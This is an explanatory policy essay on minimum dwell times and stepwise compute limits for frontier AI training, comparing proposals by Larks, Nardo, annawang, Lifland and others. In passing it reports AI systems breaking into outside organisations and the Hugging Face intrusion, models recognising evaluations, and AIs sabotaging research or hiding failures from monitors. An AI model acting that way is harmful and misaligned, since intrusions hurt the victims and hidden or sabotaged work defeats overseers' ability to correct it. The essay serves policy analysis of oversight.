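# Minimum dwell times and observation periods between steps in AI training compute

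## What a minimum dwell time is and what it is meant to achieve

A minimum dwell time is the shortest period for which a limit on the size of AI training runs must stay in place before the authorities may raise it. The idea is part of the debate over how to slow the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), or how to restart it after a halt. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as control over when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. One way to get that control is to cap the size of training runs and raise the cap in steps, with a dwell time setting the minimum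 length of each step.

### Training compute and steps

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training process adjusts as it works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, mostly floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of that size would occupy about 53,000 A100s for a week, and more in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

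More compute has tended to give more capable models. Scaling laws describe this pattern. As compute rises, a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls fairly predictably, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks. But the link is loose. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and they cite estimates that fine-tuning and other work after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a November 2026 commentary on figures OpenAI had just published, finds little difference in pre-training (the main run) between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It attributes nearly all the progress between them to later training and the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. A limit on the main run alone might not have applied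 to most of that progress. Effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms, tracks capability more closely, but regulators would find it much harder to measure.

Some proposals would still base a halt on raw FLOP because outsiders can check it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These restrictions could last for decades, and the parties could change the thresholds later. If the parties lifted such a halt all at once, developers could immediately use all the chips and algorithms they had accumulated during it. This accumulated capacity is the overhang. A stepwise restart would instead raise the limit by a set factor each time, say from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ and then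 to 10²⁵. Before each rise there would be a gate, a decision point at which the authorities allow, delay or refuse the step. The calendar plan in *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, for instance, has one gate a year.

### The test at the gate and the time before it

A gate can work without any minimum period. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. When one model fails, its developer and the others pause related work until they have analysed the problem and met certain safety thresholds. If that takes a week, the pause can last a week. With a minimum dwell time, the next step cannot begin until a set period has passed, however good the early results look.

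A minimum dwell time is needed because a period of use reveals things about a model that testing does not. A test shows how the model behaves today, under conditions that somebody thought to set up. Software engineers learned the limits of testing long ago. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, warns that no release process catches every defect before real traffic arrives, partly because test environments never quite match the live one. Microsoft similarly advises teams to widen the audience only as a release proves itself, because releases that pass every quality gate still sometimes cause unforeseen problems for users. An ordinary software team can usually roll back a bad release, so its mistakes are less serious than those at issue here.

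AI models may also recognise when they are being tested. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects them to become more aware of when they are under evaluation, in a proposal that *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length. Some faults also take time to appear. Short test periods tend to miss problems with swarms of agents, long tasks and memory, according to the forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026).

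A test window is different from a dwell time, though the two are easy to confuse. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The same survey reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. The public was not yet using the model during those weeks, so observation of wider use could begin only after the testers had finished.

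### What the time should gather

Experience of use is the record that builds up as systems do their work, and much of its value comes from its volume. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 past runs and found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These were evaluation runs, so they only approximate customers' use. But if only a handful of them involved break-ins, a sample of a few hundred would probably have included none of those.

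Incident reports to the authorities come from whoever notices a harm, often an outsider. The same month, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own AI had carried out the attack using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Other reports in 2026 took months to arrive, and such delays matter when deciding how long a hold should last.

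Independent research can settle questions that neither users nor victims are in a position to raise. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR published its finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Customer complaints would not have revealed this. It took researchers with access, so the hold has to last long enough for them to get that access, do the work and publish.

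### Design choices

A minimum dwell time rule must specify what ends the hold. The simplest choice is a date. annawang proposes a legal minimum that starts at 10 calendar days and may rise to 90. A date is easy to verify and hard to dispute, but if hardly anyone uses the new models during a 90-day hold, the developer still satisfies the rule and people learn very little. The alternative is to count exposure, which is the amount of use in which a harm could have shown itself, measured for example in conversations or in hours of work by AI agents. However, a developer can accumulate exposure quickly by running many agents at once. Ten thousand agents running for a week produce more than a million and a half agent hours, but a week is too short for harms that take six months to develop to appear.

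A hold can also end when a particular event occurs. Pachocki proposes common limits that would stay in place until developers had passed an agreed safety milestone, for example by finding a better way to watch what models do than today's monitors of their written reasoning. He would set the limits by perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better) along with other measurements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which makes their perplexity scores look better in a naive comparison. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that developers could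 game a perplexity limit, though less easily than a promise to write a viable safety case.

A minimum period, an exposure requirement and a set of conditions can be combined. Suppose the clock starts on day S, the minimum period is D, the required exposure is E and the gate has a set of conditions. The next step may come on the latest of three dates: S + D, the day exposure reaches E, and the day the conditions hold. A pure calendar rule uses only the first date, and Pachocki's proposal uses only the third. Combining them guards against moving on after a period with too little use to provide any evidence, or after a burst of use too brief to provide enough.

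If the dwell period starts when the compute limit rises, training uses up much of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training times at the frontier have grown about 1.4-fold a year and that runs longer than roughly nine months are not worthwhile. A nine-month run would leave three months of a one-year dwell for observation. Starting the period when training ends avoids this problem, and an auditor can verify that date. annawang proposes that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, and count the days from the filing.

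The minimum period could also start at internal deployment, when the company's own staff begin to use the model, or at public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that misuse, loss of control and theft of the model are all possible before any customer sees it, so it seems right to start watching at internal deployment. But if the minimum period also started then, a developer could keep the model in-house for most of it, release the model shortly before the gate, and reach the gate with almost no experience of outside use. A rule could require a separate minimum period for each stage.

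Proposals also differ in what they block during the wait. The dwell time in a stepwise plan blocks training at the next size, while annawang's wait blocks internal use of the new model for anything except safety testing. annawang's proposal deliberately allows further training, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing and would let unapplied algorithms accumulate.

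Finally, the rule must allow for the dwell time to be extended or shortened. Extending it is less troublesome than shortening it. Under the plan in *Rolling Thresholds*, the next rise is postponed if no model of the new size passes. For shortening, annawang proposes a narrow emergency exception that covers one named version of a model for one specific incident, and the body that sets the standards must later confirm it. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* includes a much wider exception to its voluntary speed limits, under which a company need not keep its commitment if it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, most companies could probably convince themselves that they had such a competitor.

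### The present pace

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Heim and Koessler used a figure of 4x in 2024. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. According to an Epoch count reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, roughly a seventh of a one-year hold.

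A dwell time slows growth only if it holds the average below the present trend. If each step multiplies the limit by k and each level lasts at least D years, the limit can grow by at most k^(1/D) a year. Doublings a year apart allow an eightfold rise in three years, compared with 125-fold on the present trend. Tenfold steps a year apart would allow faster growth than the industry has achieved without a limit, and each would have to last about 17 months to hold the average below the trend. The trend may slow. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies have been growing their compute faster than the world's total, and that once they hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year.

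### The case for holding and the case against

The case for a minimum period rests on not knowing what the next level will bring. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at the next levels of perplexity, but writes that he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. If so, no test at the gate can be complete, and time in use is one of the few ways to find what the testers left out. Time also lets people fix the problems they find. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A fixed minimum also means that nobody has to win an argument for waiting while early results look good and competitors are pressing.

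However, AI capabilities would keep improving while a compute limit stayed fixed. Epoch estimates algorithmic progress at about 3x a year, within a range of 2x to 6x, so after a year under the same FLOP limit, developers could train models with roughly three times the effective compute of those at the start. Evidence gathered in the first months would therefore concern weaker systems than those in use when the next step was due. Short holds may also achieve little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a 60-day wait before new models may assist AI research to the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. Superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at every cognitive task, arrived about four months later with that wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly behind.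 This result comes from one takeoff model and concerns a different kind of hold, but research would also continue with existing AI models under a compute limit. Developers outside the rule could catch up too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position, although he sees more sense in adjusting the speed.

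Algorithmic progress seems to be the most serious objection to a rule written in raw FLOP, because the danger at a given level of compute can grow as algorithms improve. Holding compute at one level can still be useful, but a long hold needs some check on how much models have improved under the limit.

### The law as of December 2026

No law or agreement in force appears to impose a minimum period between compute steps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP to notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Heim and Koessler's account of these duties includes no waiting period. The 2023 US executive order, which they also discuss, required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations but no waiting period, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 20 business days in the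 EU's code of practice are for evaluation.

Such legislation exists only in outline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists speed limits among five principles for a possible US law, but rejects a full stop to development as infeasible and undesirable. Leicht wrote the same month that no one knows how pacing would work in practice. Existing measures are voluntary. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and says it may lengthen the period. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The wait restricts what the company does with a finished model, but doesn't limit the size of the next training run.

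## A yearly calendar for training size

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* is a plan to limit the size of training runs directly, with a date for each stage. Larks, a pseudonymous writer, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 January 2025. All frontier companies would train, submit and release their models on the same schedule. Larks hoped this would give most of the thinking time that a pause would, while still allowing new models every year.

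### The plan month by month

Before the year begins, each company that wants to train a cutting-edge model registers its plans with the regulator, including how it expects the model to behave and what would make it halt the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the size limit, measured in FLOP or parameters, and the registered runs can start. Companies have until 30 June to submit finished models. The regulator treats all models submitted by then as if they had arrived together, and takes later ones in the order they arrive.

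The regulator tests the models from July to December, using evaluations that it continually updates and may keep partly secret. Outside parties get limited access to try to show that a model is unsafe. A company that has fixed a fault in its own model has good reason to look for the same fault in a rival's. On 31 December the regulator approves for sale the models that behaved as expected and showed no sign of misalignment, deception or other unsafe behaviour. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, then have a year to test theories and build new evaluations with these models. If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase in size until one does. Sizes two to three generations old leave the scheme, and anyone may train models of those sizes without oversight.

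The shared deadline is meant to discourage haste. Without it, a developer that finishes a month before its rivals can spend that month selling the best model on the market. Under the calendar, a model that arrives in February and one that arrives on 30 June go on sale on the same day. A developer therefore gains no sales by rushing the run or skipping its own tests, and would do better to spend the spare months making the model more likely to pass.

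A developer that is running late has the opposite incentive. If it misses the 30 June deadline, it joins a queue where order matters again, so a company with an unsolved problem in mid-June would be tempted to submit anyway. An early finisher still has an advantage, because the approval covers only commercial release and the company could use a model it finished in February for its own research until December. This matters more now that developers use their models to help build the next ones, and some later proposals restrict such use directly.

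The calendar also gives researchers less time to study models than it seems to. Larks wants to prevent runs at one size until researchers have had time to study the size below and build evaluations from it. But if the limit rises every January, the next runs can start the day after the regulator approves the current models, so the researchers' year with those models coincides with the training and testing of the next generation. They have six months before the next models reach the regulator and twelve before those go on sale, but almost no time before training starts. This may be acceptable if most of the danger comes from release, but less so if a model can do harm during training, which Larks admits the plan does not directly regulate. Delaying the next rise until the research year ends would fix the problem, but each cycle would then take two years.

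### How fast the limit would rise

Larks does not say how large each step should be, and lists the pace of the calendar among the major issues still to settle. For steps of k that each last D months,

yearly growth = k^(12/D).

For a developer whose training compute grows g-fold a year without a limit, the time to grow by k is

months needed = 12 × log k / log g.

Training compute now grows 5x a year, so a 4x step takes about 10 months and a 12-month hold barely slows growth. After three years the limit would have risen 64-fold, which an unconstrained developer would reach in 31 months, five months sooner. With 10x steps every 12 months, the developer would still be below the old limit when the new one came into force.

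*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposes a much slower rate. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so the target allows growth of about 58% a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58), or a doubling every 18 months. It would apply to everyone from 2020 to 2050. Nardo modelled it on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, as a single number that people could support for different reasons and pursue through different policies. Training compute grew at this rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. Under the target, a 4x step takes three years and a 10x step takes five.

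| Size of step | Months needed at 5x a year | Months needed under the 0.2 target | Growth in the limit with a 12-month hold | Growth in the limit with a 24-month hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 | 18 | 2x a year | 1.4x a year |
| 3x | 8 | 29 | 3x a year | 1.7x a year |
| 4x | 10 | 36 | 4x a year | 2x a year |
| 10x | 17 | 60 | 10x a year | 3.2x a year |

These figures depend on a trend that may not last. In the second half of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was growing about 2.2x a year by value. Training compute could keep growing at 5x a year for another one to two years, but only if companies gave training a larger share of their chips. If growth then fell to 2.2x, a 4x step would take 21 months, and a fixed 12-month hold would limit nobody. The regulator would need to revise the step or the hold as the trend changed.

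After choosing a yearly rate, the regulator still has to decide how to divide it into steps. It could allow a doubling each year as one 2x step every 12 months, one 4x step every 24 months, or a rise of about 6% every month. With monthly rises, each new model would be close to the last, so old tests would fit it better. But each level would last only a month, and companies would rush to release models before they went out of date. Longer holds leave more time to watch each level but make the next jump bigger.

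Nardo set the starting limit at 10²⁴ FLOP for the beginning of 2022 because, if the baseline were the date of the negotiations, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying them. This choice makes the target very strict. The limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used for GPT-4, which would have had to wait until March 2029. Nardo thinks people would lose little, since the economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. A stepwise restart from a lower level would avoid some of the baseline problem, but companies that expected the talks to settle on the largest run to date would have a reason to start a larger one first.

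In the same year, OpenAI's leaders accepted the general idea of a limit on growth. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that it may at some point be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. In May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went a little further in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), suggesting that developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to hold the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Such a limit would need an agreed way to measure capability.

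Neither document gives a rate. Altman returned to the subject after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, saying on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Jakub Pachocki's common limits depend on a safety milestone and set no yearly rate either. Pachocki did not say what the initial limit should be or when it might take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

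### Algorithms and post-training during a hold

If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year during a hold, and training compute rises by a factor of k every D months, effective compute can grow by a factor of a × k^(12/D) a year. At Epoch AI's central estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress, yearly 4x steps give 12x annual growth in effective compute, compared with 15x for an unconstrained developer. If each 4x step lasts three years, better algorithms multiply effective compute by 27 over that period, while the step multiplies it by only 4.

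Nardo tried to account for this by measuring an "effective training footprint". If an innovation cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of r, the footprint of every model trained with it is multiplied by r. The footprint also includes the compute spent on any earlier model that the developer builds on. With algorithms improving 3x a year, the limit on raw compute would have to fall by almost half each year to keep growth in the footprint at 58%. Even at 2x, the bottom of Epoch's range, it would have to fall by about a fifth. So the 0.2 target lets training runs grow gradually if the regulator counts raw FLOP, but forces developers to shrink them if it counts the effective footprint.

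Someone would also have to decide the value of r, and Larks was sceptical about this. When a commenter raised the problem of algorithms, Larks replied that regulators could probably control total compute and run established tests on a particular model, but might not be able to recognise a new algorithmic advance. Larks added that algorithms have no natural scale like FLOP. This is a fair defence of counting raw compute, but it does not make the resulting limit any tighter.

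The plan to deregulate old sizes is especially vulnerable to better algorithms. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 and rises 4x a year. By 2029 the 10²⁵ level is two generations old, and anyone may train at it without submitting the model for testing. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a run that size would have nine times the effective compute of the 2027 models, or three-quarters of what the 2028 models had when the regulator tested them. At 6x a year, the top of Epoch's range, it would have one and a half times as much as the 2028 models.

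Evidence from 2026 suggests that the pace is increasing, although it does not give a new value for a. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the history of the company's pre-training loss, which improved steeply in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Since more compute and better algorithms both lower the loss, the curve alone cannot show how much of the improvement a FLOP limit would have prevented. Pachocki also thinks that AI-driven research could produce many rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. If so, a regulator that planned its steps around 3x a year would be relying on a figure from a slower period.

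A limit on the main training run would also miss gains from later training, as OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 showed. Pre-training then began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Such a limit might therefore have had little effect for three years and a considerable effect in the fourth. Replacing FLOP with perplexity would not solve the problem, because step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself lists this as one of four weaknesses in the measure.

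Larks asks whether the regulator should approve the way a company runs a model as well as the model itself, but leaves the question open. If approval covered both, a developer that gave an approved model much more time to reason would have to submit it again. One model might then need several approvals a year, on top of the yearly round.

A hold might also push developers to work more on algorithms. Larks partly welcomes this because he thinks progress from theory is safer than progress from blind experiment, but he worries that relying on leaps of insight could make progress more sudden. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that the shift would probably be small, because companies cannot easily move staff and money from larger runs to better algorithms, and some algorithmic improvements become useful only at larger scales. On that view, algorithms would improve during a hold at roughly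 their usual pace or a little more slowly. The usual pace is still enough to cause the problems above.

### Chips that pile up

Companies would continue to buy chips during a hold. AI Impacts argues that this would cause a sudden jump only if the limit ended abruptly or developers evaded it, and if they could then catch up with where they would have been without it. It is uncertain how fully they could catch up. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would probably go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, so a company that had only bought chips would have missed some of the learning. Because of the risk of a sudden jump, AI Impacts prefers a ceiling that rises gradually to one that ends all at once. Yearly steps fit that advice, because even after a three-year postponement the limit would rise by only one step, provided the regulator kept to the planned step size.

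Unused chips pile up when a company's hardware grows faster than the limit. If the hardware grows 2.2x a year and the limit grows 4x, the backlog shrinks. Under the 0.2 target, the hardware would outgrow the limit by about 1.4x a year, or 2.7-fold in three years. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because the 2.2x measures the value of the hardware and newer chips do more computation per dollar. The slower schedule therefore gives more time to learn from each level, but it also leaves more unused capacity for a government to release if it abandons the limit.

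Spare chips don't have to sit idle, either. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies move computing power from capabilities research to other work, such as serving customers and safety research, with independent auditors checking how they divide it. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Auditing matters because companies can also move chips to research that a limit on training size does not cover. When OpenAI restricted its own training in the summer of 2026, its compute "moved rather than stopped", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

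Chips may cause more trouble by putting pressure on the regulator to approve the next limit. Epoch AI estimates that a new data centre usually takes one to two years to build, and that the largest ones, with their power plants, take up to three. A company that wanted to use the next limit on the day it came into force would have to commit the money at least a year before the regulator decided. If the regulator then postponed the step, the company couldn't use billions of dollars of equipment as it had planned. A published calendar helps companies plan, but it also encourages them to feel entitled to the next rise because they have already spent money on it.

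A common limit also lets weaker companies catch up with the leader, because all of them can reach the same training size by June. Larks considers this an advantage because it keeps power from concentrating in one company, but AI Impacts sees it as a disadvantage because a leader with several close rivals has less room to slow down when it sees a problem. The shared deadline partly addresses that concern, but only while every serious competitor takes part in the scheme.

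### A regulator that never approves

One commenter on the plan expected the regulator to impose an indefinite pause in practice as models approached superintelligence, because any such model would be at least somewhat dangerous. Larks defends the plan mainly by pointing to procedural limits on the regulator, which must keep to the schedule, may evaluate only what the law allows, and has no power over how people use a model after approval. Older training sizes also eventually leave the scheme, so Larks argues that the worst case is a delay and not a permanent ban.

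That works for a single company but not for a whole generation of models. If the regulator rejects one company's model and approves a rival's, the limit keeps rising, and after two or three more steps the rejected company can train at that size freely. But if the regulator rejects every model at a given size, no larger generation arrives, so the rejected size never becomes two generations old and the delay can last indefinitely. Counting age in years would end the delay, but anyone could then train without oversight at a size where every model had failed. An indefinite hold may well be right if every model is dangerous. But a government should make that decision openly, and under this plan the hold could happen because an official had set the pass mark too high.

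### Tests built on the previous level

Larks assumes that AI progress is continuous enough for researchers to evaluate one level of models well with tests designed around the previous level. If training compute grew in yearly 4x steps and algorithms improved 3x a year, each new level would have 12 times the effective compute of the models used to design the tests. If algorithms improved 6x a year, it would have 24 times as much.

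OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt the assumption. The company's measure of loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. According to OpenAI, nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The clearest example is mathematics. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and answers to long-standing questions then came one after another.

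In that case the old test still worked, because the same kind of problem revealed the new ability as soon as it appeared. A regulator with a similar test for a dangerous ability would have caught it in the July to December round. The assumption fails when nobody has thought to write the test. Tests also become less useful as models improve. By the time of GPT-4, the benchmarks that developers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to tell them apart.

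Larks proposes to keep updating the tests, give researchers a year with each generation and postpone the next step if no model passes. But postponement doesn't help when a test is missing, because an ability that nobody tested for won't stop a model from passing. Smaller steps would help, since each generation would differ less from the one before.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving AI evaluators read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators would forecast the probability of specific disasters up to a year ahead, and their forecasts would trigger regulation. Regulators would then rely less on finding dangerous abilities after they exist, and could be warned before a model reached the June deadline. But the forecasters would need to do much better than people have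 done so far. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as remarking of OpenAI's graph that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where.

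## A nine-month delay before models may help build their successors

Larks's calendar would let a developer use a finished model in its own research while the regulator was still testing it. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed restricting that use directly, in a piece for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for detailed scenarios of AI development. Companies could use a model to help with AI research only after a waiting period from the end of its training. Their best guess for this period is at least nine months. A developer could still sell a new model at once, and could start training a larger one as long as no model still in its waiting period helped with the work.

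### How the delay works

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January. Customers can use it immediately, but the developer's researchers can at first use only models that finished training by the previous 1 April. They can start using the new model in their work on 1 October. If they then take three months to build a successor with it, the two models are a year apart. Without the rule, the same cycle could take three months, so the delay would cut four rounds of self-improvement a year to one.

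The rule restricts developers most when progress is fast. At the present rate of progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a nine-month-old model trails the newest by about 10 points. If automated research tripled that pace, it would trail by more than 30 points, and the developer would be working with a much weaker assistant. The regulator would not have to notice the acceleration or change the rule for this to happen. Lifland and colleagues hope that this will win over people who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself, since if those people are right, the delay would be a small burden.

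The delay would also tend to put a model in the public's hands before it sped up the developer's own research, which gives society more time to respond. The rule does not require a release, but most developers would release anyway because nine months without sales is expensive. However, a developer that thought its model too dangerous to sell could keep it in-house for nine months and then use it for research, with no outside experience of it. People would most want a model like that to be observed first, so a regulator could also require outside exposure during the nine months.

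Lifland and colleagues also want to postpone the point at which AIs could sabotage AI research or train the next model to serve their own goals. The delay does this, but it would reveal less about whether a given model is inclined to do either, because AI research is the one job the model may not do during the wait. Customers might catch it deceiving them about ordinary code, which would be a useful warning, but testing how it behaves as a researcher would require an exemption.

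Exemptions make the auditors' job harder, because they would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. Some cases are easy, such as designing a training method. But a model that speeds up the software for serving customers may also have made training cheaper, and an engineer who asks it to fix a data pipeline may be preparing the next training run. Lifland and colleagues, who think auditors could make these judgments with some practice, would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

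The auditors would also need to know when training ended. Developers keep adjusting models after the main run, and if every adjustment restarted the nine-month wait, a regularly updated model would never qualify. If no adjustment did, a company could add nine months of improvements to an old model and it would still count as old. The fingerprint in annawang's proposal would solve this by tying the wait to one exact version.

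Nine months is far longer than Anthropic's voluntary 14 days or the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei recommends. Researchers could still use older models, but these would be weaker assistants than the ones available under the 60-day wait that Gould and Bostock modelled.

### Compute shares and a limit on risk

The same post offers an alternative that does not require identifying AI research. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Some of the safety work would also improve capabilities, which Lifland and colleagues count as another 5%.

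Publication is meant to spare auditors from arguing about what counts as safety research, since a company that used its safety share for capabilities research would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. With too much openness, however, researchers might avoid studying the company's best models for fear of leaking how they work. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a 5% safety share, allow some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement produced safety results. They would also forbid companies to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because a friendly customer could otherwise do a developer's research for it.

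In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, suggested a milder split of compute. He guesses that frontier companies spend about half their compute on research and training. He thinks that cutting this share to 20% might slow progress by 25% to 50%, and that a government could verify the cut without much expertise.

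Compared with the shares, the nine-month rule would allow faster progress at low capability levels and force slower progress at high ones. Lifland and colleagues prefer that pattern but think a well-run limit on risk would be better than either. Under such a limit, independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and might require each company to stay below 1% a month.

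The 1% monthly limit comes from an example. At full speed, AI might take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Lifland and colleagues suppose that regulation could reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk would be 42%, which is close to that figure. But a monthly limit does not cap the total risk. If slower development stretched the same period to 30 months and the limit stayed at 1%, the combined risk could reach 60%.

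Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that even a 1% monthly risk is enormous, and compare it with the US aviation regulator's ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They still like a risk limit because it rewards companies for choosing safer but less efficient designs and lets them advance when the evidence is good. A minimum wait does neither. However, an auditor can check a minimum wait from the dates in a log, whereas a risk limit depends on assessors, whom companies can lobby and a hostile government can pressure to punish a company it dislikes. Nobody has yet shown that assessors can tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one, so a risk limit seems more suitable as an added condition for advancing than as a replacement for a minimum wait.

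### The long hold in "AI 2040: Plan A"

A month earlier, the same group, AI Futures Project, had published *AI 2040*, a plan with a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it on 9 July as a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

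Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who helped with the scenario, describes the United States and China agreeing in the late 2020s to regulate AI jointly. In the scenario, they take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can inspect. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Developers must publish their research so that everyone can see and object to what the others are doing.

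In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising. By then the best models are at about the level of top human experts, and the developers put huge numbers of them to work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where other AIs monitor them. Around 2040, once people are very confident in the results, development moves on to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten describes the pause as lasting about ten years, although its own dates allow only about five. The pause has no fixed end and continues if alignment is still unsolved.

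Kokotajlo calls ten years for the whole delay a nice round number that is close to what the group's modelling suggested. He would hold for longer if alignment research were going badly or society were in turmoil, and for less time if the agreement were about to collapse. He is much surer that three months would be too short. Developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to restart training with a different design. A capable AI with the wrong goals could also hide some failures until hiding them no longer mattered.

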